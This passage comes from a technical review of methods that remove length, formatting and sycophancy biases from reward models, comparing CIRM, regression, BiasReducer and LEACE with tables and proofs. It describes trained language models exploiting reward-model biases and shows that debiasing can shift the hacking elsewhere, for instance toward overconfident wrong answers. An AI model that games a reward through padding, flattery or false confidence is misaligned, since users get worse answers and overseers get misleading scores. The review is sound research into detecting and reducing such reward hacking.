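| with regression | 90.08% | 93.45% | 85.95% |
| with CIRM | 86.80% | 95.25% | 78.02% |
| GRM-2B | 88.96% | 89.94% | 89.34% |
| with penalty | 89.13% | 88.14% | 90.99% |
| with regression | 88.71% | 90.62% | 88.35% |
| with CIRM | 89.13% | 90.17% | 89.42% |

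RewardBench favors short answers. Huang and colleagues note that always choosing the shorter response scores 60% on the benchmark and 90% on its harder chat questions. When they varied γ, which scales the length curve subtracted from the score, the average gain across 33 models peaked at γ = 1.4. This subtracts more than the whole curve, so the corrected score penalizes length. The gain at the peak was 3.14 points, only slightly more than the 2.93 points at γ = 1.

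FsfairX's accuracy still rises from 86.5% to 89.7% when the two groups are weighted equally, so the gain is not only due to one group being larger. The length bonus was a shortcut that made the model misrank many pairs in which the shorter response was better, and the regression corrected far more of these than it newly misranked among the other pairs.

The effect of regression on GRM-2B depended on the dataset. On RewardBench, it slightly helped pairs with a longer chosen response and hurt those with a shorter one, the reverse of its effect on RM-Bench. This is likely because the method fits a new curve to each dataset, and this model's scores on RewardBench probably fell a little with length. The "length bias" that regression removes therefore depends on both the model and the dataset, whereas ablation removes the same direction wherever the model is used.

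### Is CIRM precise or weak?

Shinoda and colleagues present CIRM as a way to avoid the trade-off between accuracy on pairs where style helps and accuracy on pairs where it hurts, since it barely lowers accuracy on either. Such a small drop can mean that the edit removed style and left quality intact, or that it removed very little of anything.

After CIRM, FsfairX's gap between Easy and Hard accuracy widened slightly, from 38.6 to 39.9 points, and its Normal accuracy didn't change. CIRM also had little effect on the preferences the model assigned to new data. When the model picked the best and worst of five responses to each prompt, the best was longer than the worst 63.2% of the time before CIRM and 63.4% after. The penalty and the regression both lowered this to about 41%, which means the model then favoured shorter responses.

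In GRM-2B, CIRM had a modest effect. The share of longer winners fell from 54.9% to 51.7%, and the share of winners with more exclamation marks fell from 67.6% to 61.9%. On RM-Bench, the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy narrowed by 2.4 points, while Normal accuracy rose by 0.4 points. A precise edit should produce this pattern, but CIRM removed only about 6% of the style bonus.

Other results suggest that a stronger edit need not reduce accuracy much more. Sun and colleagues zeroed the ten autoencoder features that responded most strongly and consistently to Markdown. In a different version of the Gemma-based GRM model, Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 83.3% and Hard rose from 39.1% to 44.8%, while Normal stayed within 0.1 points. By the calculation above, the edit removed about 23% of the bonus. Across six Llama-based models, on average, Hard rose by 7.3 points, Easy fell by 5.1 and Normal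 by 1.0.

Shinoda and colleagues suggest that CIRM did little for FsfairX because the search chose so few neurons. This may be a result of how the search was set up. If it selected for accuracy on the 500 examples, as seems likely, its criterion did not favor settings that removed style over those that left the model nearly untouched. Raising k in FsfairX and plotting accuracy on all three splits would show whether suppressing more neurons helps. If Hard improved while Normal held steady, the method would be precise but applied to too few neurons.

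### Training language models on the corrected preferences

Shinoda and colleagues then used the corrected scores to train Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. For each of 60,000 prompts, the reward model scored five responses, and they paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

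On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own. The length-controlled win rate adjusts the plain win rate for differences in answer length. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o graded answers from 1 to 10.

| | Llama, GRM-2B | Llama, FsfairX | Gemma, GRM-2B | Gemma, FsfairX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Length-controlled win rate** | | | | |
| Uncorrected | 37.53% | 37.78% | 58.77% | 55.32% |
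| Penalty | 44.49% | 44.03% | 61.52% | 60.96% |
| Regression | 39.77% | 43.11% | 59.92% | 60.60% |
| CIRM | 41.89% | 39.49% | 59.19% | 57.76% |
| **Plain win rate** | | | | |
| Uncorrected | 47.47% | 49.74% | 57.24% | 58.56% |
| Penalty | 40.18% | 46.88% | 50.04% | 54.56% |
| Regression | 47.59% | 47.07% | 55.55% | 51.32% |
| CIRM | 50.13% | 51.19% | 56.62% | 60.52% |
| **MT-Bench** | | | | |
| Uncorrected | 7.45 | 7.64 | 8.01 | 8.07 |
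| Penalty | 7.29 | 7.60 | 7.84 | 8.16 |
| Regression | 7.58 | 7.44 | 7.87 | 7.96 |
| CIRM | 7.53 | 7.62 | 7.89 | 8.15 |

Which correction is best depends on how the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, treats length. The simple length penalty has the highest length-controlled win rate in all four settings. CIRM has the highest plain win rate in three, and models trained with it write answers about as long as those trained on uncorrected scores. With Llama and FsfairX, answers averaged 2,368 characters without correction, 2,345 with CIRM and 1,881 with the penalty. The plain win rate overstates CIRM's performance if GPT-4 Turbo prefers long answers regardless of their quality, but controlling for length gives the penalty an unfair advantage if longer answers are often more useful.

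With Gemma and GRM-2B, both the plain win rate and the MT-Bench grade fell under CIRM, though Shinoda and colleagues describe its improvement as consistent. With FsfairX, the win rates rose by 1.5 to 2.4 points, but a win rate near 50% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, not counting variation between training runs. The MT-Bench grades with CIRM and with no correction never differ by more than 0.12. Differences that small mean little, because the grade ranged from 7.29 to 7.81 when Shinoda and colleagues left one feature at a time out of CIRM.

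In an earlier, similar experiment, Huang and colleagues found a larger benefit from regression. For Llama 3 with FsfairX, regression raised the length-controlled win rate from 41.8% to 51.4%, and the penalty raised it to 50.0%. The win rate rose steadily as γ increased from 0 to 1. They also tested the trained models on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, where a judge's length bias matters much less. DPO lowered the average from 62.7 to 60.5 with uncorrected scores, but only to 61.9 with regression. The other three combinations of language model and reward model showed the same pattern. So the length signal that regression removed was not helping these abilities, even though removing it from FsfairX's scores lowered its accuracy on RM-Bench's Easy pairs by nearly 29 points.

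## Editing the reward head under an accuracy limit

In the experiments so far, researchers mostly made an edit first and then measured how much accuracy was lost. BiasReducer, which Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, first fixes how much accuracy an edit may lose on ordinary preference pairs, then makes the strongest edit within that limit. Three of its five developers also worked on HARVE. Both methods change only the reward head, but BiasReducer doesn't need a collection of flawed answers, and it selects which biases to correct for each new dataset.

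### An encoder with named coordinates

BiasReducer covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. To find them in the hidden state, it trains an encoder on 53,678 pairs from a public preference dataset. For each pair, the encoder converts the difference Δh between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses into 128 to 256 numbers, called coordinates. It keeps the half with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then rebuilds Δh from what remains.

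With an ordinary sparse autoencoder, like those Sun and colleagues used, someone has to work out after training what each coordinate represents. BiasReducer instead reserves one coordinate for each attribute and adds terms to the training loss that tie the coordinate to that attribute. The length coordinate, for example, is trained to track the difference in word count more closely than any other coordinate does, and to rise when a response is rewritten to be longer and fall when it is made shorter. One further coordinate captures changes that rewriting causes regardless of its purpose.

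On held-out pairs, the correlation between a coordinate and its measured attribute averaged 0.55, compared with 0.26 for the best-matching coordinates of an unsupervised encoder. At a correlation of 0.55, a coordinate accounts for only about 30% of the variance in its attribute. A reward head that no longer depends on the length coordinate could therefore still depend on length.

### The direction and the edit

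For each attribute, BiasReducer applies the encoder to individual responses and computes the covariance of every entry of the hidden state h with the attribute's coordinate z. The result is a direction C = Cov(h, z), and the edited head is

w' = w − λ (w·C / C·C) C

The strength λ works like α in HARVE's edit. At λ = 1, the score and the coordinate have zero covariance across the training responses.

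C includes everything that varies with the coordinate, which can include quality. These directions can be broad. For Skywork-Qwen-1.7B, one of the five reward models tested, BiasReducer ranked sycophancy as the most important attribute to correct on the Hard split of RM-Bench, and the sycophancy edit raised accuracy by 4.4 points. RM-Bench doesn't vary how much a response agrees with the user, so the sycophancy direction evidently captures other features of style too.

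### What leaving out whitening changes

Liu and colleagues took the idea from LEACE but left out the whitening. Under a frozen head, LEACE is also equivalent to an edit of w, which makes the two easy to compare. With Σ for the covariance matrix of h:

- BiasReducer at λ = 1: w' = w − (w·C / C·C) C
- LEACE: w' = w − (w·C / C·Σ⁻¹C) Σ⁻¹C

Both heads satisfy w'·C = 0, and both edits delete the same direction, C, from the hidden state. BiasReducer makes the smallest change to the weights that achieves zero covariance, while LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change to the scores. Of all the heads with zero covariance, LEACE's therefore gives scores that correlate most strongly with the original scores.

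Suppose, for example, that h has three uncorrelated, normally distributed entries with variances 1, 9 and 1. Their covariances with the style are 1, 1 and 0, and the head gives each a weight of 1. The second entry varies a lot but is only weakly correlated with the style, so most of its contribution to the score is unrelated to style.

| | Edited head | Correlation with old score | Pairs that change order |
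|---|---|---|---|
| Without whitening | (0, 0, 1) | 0.30 | 40% |
| LEACE | (−0.8, 0.8, 1) | 0.82 | 19% |

Without whitening, the edit discards the second entry. LEACE keeps most of it and offsets its covariance with the style by giving the first entry a negative weight.

We don't know whether the difference is this large in real reward models. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues described mean projection, which also omits whitening, as highly comparable to LEACE, although LEACE did somewhat less harm in their tests on BERT.

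Searches in December 2026 found no study that applies LEACE to a reward model's hidden states and reports accuracy on held-out preference pairs. The closest is Fein and colleagues' INLP check. A comparison with LEACE would be easy to add to BiasReducer. BiasReducer's training set contains more than 107,000 responses, enough to estimate Σ for hidden states of 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions, and testing on its held-out pairs would show whether whitening preserves accuracy.

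### A limit of two points

BiasReducer tries twelve values of λ, from 0.125 to 2. For each, it measures the average change in scores and the loss in accuracy on 13,172 held-out pairs from the same dataset as the training pairs. It then picks the value that changes the scores most while losing no more than 2 percentage points of accuracy. Because the change in scores is proportional to λ, this is the largest λ that the limit allows. The rule does not favor λ = 1, where the covariance is zero.

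The held-out set is large enough to enforce the limit accurately. If an edit reversed the model's ranking of 10% of the pairs, the standard error of the net change in accuracy would be about 0.3 points.

However, Liu and colleagues do not report any model's accuracy on these pairs before or after editing, so an edit may have lost the full two points or nothing. Without the starting accuracy, it is also hard to judge how serious a two-point loss would be. It would increase errors by 40% in a model that began at 95%, but by only 8% in one that began at 75%. Although the pairs were new to the encoder, the reward models may have already trained on them. A model that had would rank many of the pairs by wide margins, so a stronger edit would fit within the limit.

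The limit applies to the net change in accuracy, so it can miss a swap like those on RM-Bench. Suppose the longer response won 58% of the held-out pairs. An edit that lowered accuracy by 12 points on those pairs and raised it by 12 points on the rest would reduce overall accuracy by only 1.9 points, so BiasReducer would accept it. Splitting the held-out pairs by whether the winner is longer, as Shinoda and colleagues did with RewardBench, would reveal the swap.

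The limit can also block a good edit. In the earlier worked example, where annotators rewarded length just as the model did, a perfect measure of quality scored 10.6 points below the biased model, so a two-point limit would have rejected it. Whether an edit passes also depends on which pairs are used to measure the loss. The tenfold length penalty that Li and colleagues tried would have failed a limit measured on RewardBench but passed one measured on RM-Bench.

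### Choosing edits for each dataset

Once BiasReducer has a direction and a strength for each attribute, it can reuse them on any dataset. It ranks the attributes on the new responses twice, once by the covariance between the original score and the attribute's coordinate, and once by the average change in score that the edit would cause. It then adds the two ranks and gives priority to the lowest total. BiasReducer-S makes only the top-ranked edit, while BiasReducer-M combines up to four and applies the two-point limit to the combined edit.

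For Skywork-Qwen-1.7B on RM-Bench-Hard, BiasReducer-M combined edits for sycophancy (λ = 0.875), formatting and length (both 0.5), and confidence (0.25). On a dataset built around long responses, it put length first, with λ = 1.5.

BiasReducer-M applies its edits in sequence along directions that may overlap, so a later edit can restore part of what an earlier one removed. Fein and colleagues instead made their directions perpendicular before removing several at once. Interference between edits may be why allowing more of them didn't always help. On the dataset of long responses, Skywork-Qwen-1.7B gained 16.4 points with one edit, 20.8 with up to three and 13.0 with up to six.

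BiasReducer makes this choice without using data on which responses people preferred. This makes it easy to use, but it cannot distinguish a bias from a justified preference. If the longer responses in a new dataset really are better, a good reward model's scores will covary with length, and BiasReducer may prioritize removing length there too.

### Gains on three benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested BiasReducer on three benchmarks that focus on bias. RM-Bench-Hard is the Hard split of RM-Bench. JudgeBiasBench uses rewritten responses to test whether superficial qualities, such as length, assertiveness or appeals to authority, sway a judge. Arena-StyleConflict, which they built, contains 1,000 pairs from a public collection of human votes on chatbot answers. In every pair, the response people rejected is at least 1.3 times as long as the one they preferred and has at least as much Markdown.

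The table shows accuracy before and after editing with BiasReducer-M.

| | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | 60.0% → 66.9% | 22.9% → 39.7% | 73.9% → 75.6% |
| GRM-3B | 48.9% → 54.1% | 36.2% → 43.6% | 70.1% → 78.9% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6% → 55.4% | 20.3% → 56.1% | 63.2% → 76.6% |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.3% → 63.9% | 50.7% → 69.6% | 57.8% → 63.7% |
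| GRM-8B | 50.9% → 63.9% | 34.1% → 45.2% | 70.1% → 74.7% |
| Mean gain | +8.3 | +18.0 | +6.9 |

The single-edit version gained 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points. Fine-tuning the same models on extra preference pairs designed to reduce bias gained 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points, but beat BiasReducer-M on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models.

The direction of the edit made a large difference. When Liu and colleagues replaced C with the vector the decoder uses to rebuild an attribute's contribution to Δh, the mean gains fell to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 points. They conclude that identifying an attribute is not enough and that the edit also needs a direction relevant to the reward. But C is computed without the reward head or the scores. A simpler explanation is that C includes everything that varies with the attribute and is weighted towards the directions in which the hidden states vary most, so editing along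 it changes scores more. Some of the extra effect may come from features other than the named attribute.

Two of their other tests support this explanation. Removing the training term that ties each coordinate to its measured attribute lowered the average correlation between them from 0.55 to 0.17, but BiasReducer-M kept most of its gains on RM-Bench-Hard (7.1 points) and Arena-StyleConflict (13.7). It lost more than half only on JudgeBiasBench (2.8). With an unsupervised encoder, the single edit still gained 4.4 points on RM-Bench-Hard, and for GRM-3B it did better than the supervised version on two of the three benchmarks. A useful control would edit along the covariance directions of coordinates with no assigned meaning.

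### Gains from going past erasure

On Arena-StyleConflict, some of the largest gains came from penalising style. The table shows the gain, in percentage points, from the single edit at two fixed strengths and at the strength BiasReducer chose under its accuracy limit.

| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ chosen under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | 1.6 | 4.0 | 16.4 |
| GRM-3B | 1.4 | 11.2 | 6.0 |
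| RM-Mistral-7B | 7.4 | 21.5 | 31.4 |
| InternLM2-7B | 2.0 | 4.3 | 16.3 |
| GRM-8B | 1.4 | 22.0 | 8.4 |

For Skywork-Qwen-1.7B and InternLM2-7B, removing the whole covariance (λ = 1) gained about 4 points, and raising λ further gained the other 12. Above λ = 1, the head penalizes responses that lie further along C. This may partly compensate for the coordinate's imperfect match with the attribute, since some length bonus can survive at λ = 1. But the gains don't show where correction ends and overcorrection begins, because a stronger length penalty keeps improving accuracy on this benchmark.

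In the two GRM models, the limit stopped the edit before λ = 1, so full removal must have lowered accuracy on the held-out pairs by more than two points. But for GRM-8B, full removal would have raised accuracy on the style-conflict pairs in RM-Bench-Hard by 22.8 points, instead of the 9.2 gained under the limit. The limit treats a drop in accuracy the same way whether the model lost information about quality or a shortcut based on style.

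### The pairs that would show the cost

Style-conflict pairs can't measure how much overall accuracy an edit loses because they leave out the pairs where style and quality agree. Arena-StyleConflict excludes every pair in which people preferred the longer, more formatted response, and a length edit is most likely to do harm on those pairs. A rule that always picks the shorter response would therefore score 100% on the benchmark, regardless of content. If the excluded pairs made up 60% of the data before filtering, a 12-point loss in accuracy on them would cancel an 18-point gain on the rest.

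Liu and colleagues give no results for the Easy and Normal splits of RM-Bench, which would show part of this cost. An experiment by Sun and colleagues illustrates how much those splits can reveal. They took the Markdown features they had found in one Skywork reward model and suppressed the same features in five other models built on the same version of Llama. Two of the results were:

| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
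|---|---|---|---|
| URM-8B | 83.9% → 72.7% | 73.7% → 72.6% | 53.7% → 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 reward model | 91.9% → 54.2% | 73.8% → 63.4% | 33.9% → 62.3% |

The edit raised Hard accuracy by 28.4 points on the Tülu model and by 14.2 points on URM-8B. But it also lowered Normal accuracy by 10.4 points on the Tülu model, compared with only 1.1 on URM-8B, so it damaged the Tülu model's ability to judge content. Sun and colleagues suggest that the Tülu model had used the features targeted by the edit to assess clarity and structure.

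BiasReducer's accuracy limit makes damage as large as the Tülu model's unlikely, since a ten-point loss on pairs matched in style would probably lower accuracy on ordinary pairs by more than two points. There is also some evidence that the edit did not reverse RM-Mistral's style bias on RM-Bench. With domains weighted equally, the edited model scores 49.0% on Hard, well below the unedited model's 67.1% on Normal in 2024. For the other models, the published results don't rule out a moderate loss of quality signal or a new preference for plain answers.

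### Best-of-N selection and training with GRPO

The downstream tests measure quality more directly. Liu and colleagues trained two language models by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one with the original RM-Mistral-7B and one with the version edited by BiasReducer-M. In GRPO, a model writes several responses to each prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. Claude Sonnet 5 then graded the quality of answers to 100 new prompts from 1 to 10. It had instructions not to reward length, formatting or a confident tone, and to flag unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy separately.

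| | Quality | Needlessly verbose | Sycophantic | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | | | | |
| Before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Original reward model | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Edited reward model | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | | | | |
| Before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Original reward model | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Edited reward model | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

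Both language models wrote shorter, less padded answers with the edited reward model than with the original, and their quality grades were as good or better. In best-of-N selection with 16, 64 or 256 candidates, the edited reward model also picked answers that were 10% to 17% shorter and had quality grades 0.01 to 0.23 points higher. If the edit had removed much useful information, these grades should have fallen.

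The evidence is limited. With 100 prompts and one training run per condition, the drop in verbosity is a little over two standard errors for each language model, and the difference in sycophancy for Qwen3-4B is four answers. RM-Mistral-7B also had the lowest starting accuracy of the five reward models on both RM-Bench-Hard and Arena-StyleConflict, so it had the most room to improve when its style bonus was removed. InternLM2-7B would be a harder test because it already ranked half of the Arena-StyleConflict pairs correctly before its edit.

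## Why accuracy after erasure cannot show that a bias is gone

BiasReducer's two-point limit, like most of the measurements so far, relies on a fixed set of responses. A language model trained with the edited reward model will write different ones. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, first released in May 2026, Lamparth and colleagues prove that this difference can hide whether an edit removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or did harm. Three of the five researchers also worked on the length-direction experiments of Fein and colleagues, so their criticism also applies to their own method.

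### From test responses to trained responses

The language model in training is called the policy, and its starting version is the reference policy. Training usually penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy, with a strength β. If training finds the best possible trade-off, the probability of response y to prompt x becomes proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses have a style that raises their reward by 1.5, and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of that style by e³, about 20, so it appears in about 17% of the trained policy's responses. The flaw would barely affect accuracy on a test set in which 1% of responses have the style.

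The edit itself may also fail on responses that the policy writes later. LEACE, for example, guarantees zero covariance between score and length only on the responses used to fit it.

### Success, substitution and overcorrection

Lamparth and colleagues classify an edit by comparing a policy trained with the original reward model to one trained with the edited version. They check whether true quality changed and whether the average of any untargeted spurious feature changed.

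| | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| **Quality rises** | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| **Quality unchanged** | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| **Quality falls** | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A feature counts as spurious if knowing it doesn't change the quality we expect, given the prompt and the other listed features. Length often isn't spurious by this definition, because a longer answer may cover more. A shift towards length then doesn't count as substitution, so the classification can miss some cases.

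### The proof

The proof constructs four situations in which every test score is the same but the trained policies differ. Each response has three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, while the reward model adds all three:

r = length + confidence + quality

The features of the test responses are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance one. The edit subtracts length, leaving r' = confidence + quality. Accuracy on pairs labelled by quality rises from 69.6% to 75.0%, by the arcsine formula used earlier.

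The four situations differ only in the reference policy. Its features also have mean zero and variance one, but length may be correlated with confidence or quality. When scores are linear and features are normal, training shifts the average of each feature by the sum of its covariances with all the features, each multiplied by that feature's weight in the score, divided by β. The edit changes only the weight on length, from 1 to 0. It therefore changes the trained policy's average for any feature by

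−Cov(length, feature)/β

With β = 1, the results are:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in length | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

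The test responses, their scores and their true quality are identical in all four rows, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish the rows, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every test response. Checking that the trained policy writes shorter responses doesn't help either, because length falls by the same amount in every row.

Confidence falls in the substitution row, although the word "substitution" suggests it would rise. The row still fits the definition, which includes shifts in either direction. The proof also works with a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence, in which case confidence rises by 0.5 while quality falls.

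The proof assumes that β is fixed, that training reaches the optimum, and that no listed feature is redundant. Scores must also be bounded, which Lamparth and colleagues ensure by cutting off the normal distributions at a large finite value. They use normal distributions and linear scores to get exact formulas, but the result doesn't require real models to have either.

A more important condition is that all four reference policies differ from the test distribution. If the test responses came from the reference policy, an evaluator who knew β could weight each response by exp(r/β) to estimate what training would produce. This estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely generates.

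The theorem shows that such situations exist, not that they are common. The abstract on the conference's page stated that the three outcomes "produce identical observables". Lamparth and colleagues now write that the outcomes "can produce" them, and this weaker wording matches the proof.

A companion theorem shows that measuring quality and the other spurious features on both trained policies is enough to identify the outcome. The theorem is nearly true by definition, since those measurements define the outcomes. Applying it also requires a complete list of spurious features, which nobody has for real text.

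### A length penalty that lowered factual accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in practice by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by GRPO with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from the score, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds for 600 steps.

They then asked the trained models 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and had each model state the probability that its answer was correct. The AUROC in the table measures how well this stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

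| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

With the length penalty at λ = 8, responses were shorter and multiple-choice accuracy held steady, but the model got many more trivia questions wrong and its stated confidence rose slightly. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution. They attribute it to reward models scoring confident wording higher and to the length penalty discouraging hedges, which take up tokens.

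The fall in accuracy is clearer than the rise in confidence. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, 15 from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. Without those 4 points, the result would count as overcorrection. The experiment did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change, or whether the models refused more questions. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%.

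The penalty may also have been stronger than an erasure would be. Training without it lengthened responses by 12 tokens. At λ = 4 they were about as long as before training, and at λ = 8 they were 22 tokens shorter. The stronger setting therefore seems to have penalised length rather than just cancelled a bonus for it. At λ = 4, which is closer to cancelling the bonus, the changes in confidence and accuracy could have been due to chance.

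Sycophancy, measured by how often the models changed their answers when a user objected, did not change significantly. However, Lamparth and colleagues found a link between length and sycophancy in different data, a set of 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. A reward for brevity could therefore also favour endorsement, although the association is observational.

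### Applying the argument to an erased direction

The same example shows that the theorem covers direction erasure. Let the three features be the entries of the final hidden state h, with a reward head w = (1, 1, 1). Ablating the length direction v = (1, 0, 0) gives the head (0, 1, 1), which is the edit in the proof. LEACE gives the same head because the test features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. All four outcomes are therefore possible even with perfect linear guardedness on the test responses.

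In real models, ablation differs from the edit that Lamparth and colleagues take as standard. That edit subtracts a multiple of measured length, chosen so that the score's regression weights on the other listed features stay the same on the test data. Ablation removes everything along v, including any part of another style that lies there. If u is a direction for confidence, the head's weight on it changes from w·u to

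w'·u = w·u − (w·v)(v·u)

Suppose the weight on confidence, w·u, is 0.2, the weight on length, w·v, is −0.4 (a length penalty), and v·u is 0.3. Ablating length raises the weight on confidence to 0.32. If the model had a length bonus of the same size instead, ablating length would lower the weight on confidence to 0.08. Erasure can therefore strengthen or weaken a second bias inside the reward model before any training takes place. Researchers who have found several style directions can check for this by computing a few dot products.

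Overlap between two biases may sometimes help, because removing a shared direction might reduce both. *Adversarial Reward Auditing* found, in Lamparth and colleagues' summary, that responses exploiting length bias and responses exploiting sycophancy lie in nearly the same region of a reward model's hidden states, and that a policy trained to exploit one bias also exploited the other more. In the Reddit replies, by contrast, the endorsing responses were shorter. The correlation between two biases can apparently differ in sign between settings, and the four reference policies in the proof differ in this kind of correlation.

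Erasure also shrinks the spread of the scores, which accuracy doesn't measure because it depends only on how responses are ranked. Halving every score leaves accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β. In the proof's example, removing length lowers the standard deviation of the test scores from 1.73 to 1.41. This has the same effect as rescaling the edited scores to their original spread and raising β by 22%. A policy trained with the edited model may therefore write shorter responses partly because training changed it less overall. Rescaling the edited scores to their original spread separates this effect from the effect of removing length.

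### How well accuracy predicts training outcomes

Accuracy does partly predict the results of training. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on labels with increasing amounts of noise. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the quality of the resulting responses was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO, a reinforcement-learning method. But the noise made some of the models much worse than others. Predicting the effect of an edit that changes accuracy by one or two points is harder, and models with similar accuracy gave quite different results.

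The choice of test responses also matters. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set predicted which reward model would produce the best policy much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, which was negatively correlated with the outcome. Researchers studying erasure could therefore learn more from preference pairs built on the prompts they plan to train on, though these pairs still wouldn't reveal shifts in other biases.

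Not every failure comes from differences between the test responses and those the trained model writes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a scorer can be badly wrong even about responses close to those the untrained model writes. A good fixed test can catch such errors, as RM-Bench does when a reward model picks a wrong answer that is more elaborate than the correct one.

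A shift in behaviour after debiasing isn't always harmful. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), researchers trained a language model on mathematics using the score from a critic, a network that rates the model's answers. The critic favoured short answers, partly for good reason, since accuracy fell from 92% among the shortest tenth of answers to 14% at the length limit. They corrected for the remaining length bias at four strengths. Answers became 35.2% shorter during training with no correction and 33.6% longer with full correction, so the score still depended on length in a way that training could exploit. Even so, the fully corrected run solved 29.2% of problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, which was the best result in the paper.

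### Evidence an erasure study could collect

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing reward-model bias and found that none had reported enough to show that it worked. Quality fell in at least one test for five of the methods. It rose for twelve, but too few other features were tracked, and the outcome for the other thirteen was unclear. BiasReducer, which the review does not include, came closer to showing success by training two language models from different families and grading sycophancy separately, but its tests did not track confidence.

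They ask developers to run the edited reward model in best-of-N selection or a short training run, with at least two reference policies from different model families. Developers should report the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting responses, along with the spread of scores before and after the edit. Developers should also fit the edit on more than one kind of data, such as human and AI preference labels. If quality falls, they should test weaker versions of the edit.

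Much of this is cheap when the edit affects only the final layer. At strength c, the score of a response is

r_c = r − c(w·v)(v·h)

A researcher can generate the candidates once, store each one's original score and its component along v, and then calculate its score at any erasure strength from those two numbers. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the length ablation on AlpacaEval with 64 responses to each of 512 prompts, so 65,536 stored numbers would be enough to repeat the selection at any strength. The same method works for *HARVE*, where the two numbers are w·h and (Pw)·h if P projects onto the span of its hacking directions.

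The researcher can also use the stored scores to approximate training at different values of β, by picking each candidate with probability proportional to exp(r_c/β) instead of always taking the best response. As the number of candidates grows, this converges on the ideal trained policy. Checking the mathematics answers already measures quality, and a program can count words, formatting and hedging phrases. Measuring stated confidence and sycophancy requires extra prompts or a judge, and using a second reference policy requires a second set of candidates.

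Testing weaker edits does not always reveal why full erasure failed. In the proof's overcorrection case, quality falls in proportion to the edit strength c, so no strength helps. Length carried no information about quality in the test responses, but it did in the reference policy's responses, so the drop can be mistaken for a sign that the edit removed useful information.

Stored candidates cannot fully replace training, because they contain only what the reference policy is likely to write. A policy in training can gradually reach responses that would almost never appear among 64 samples. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) criticises one-off repairs for this reason and monitors the reward model's hidden states for signs of exploitation throughout training. An erasure study could do something similar with little extra work by regularly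 recording how far the policy's responses have moved along each known style direction.
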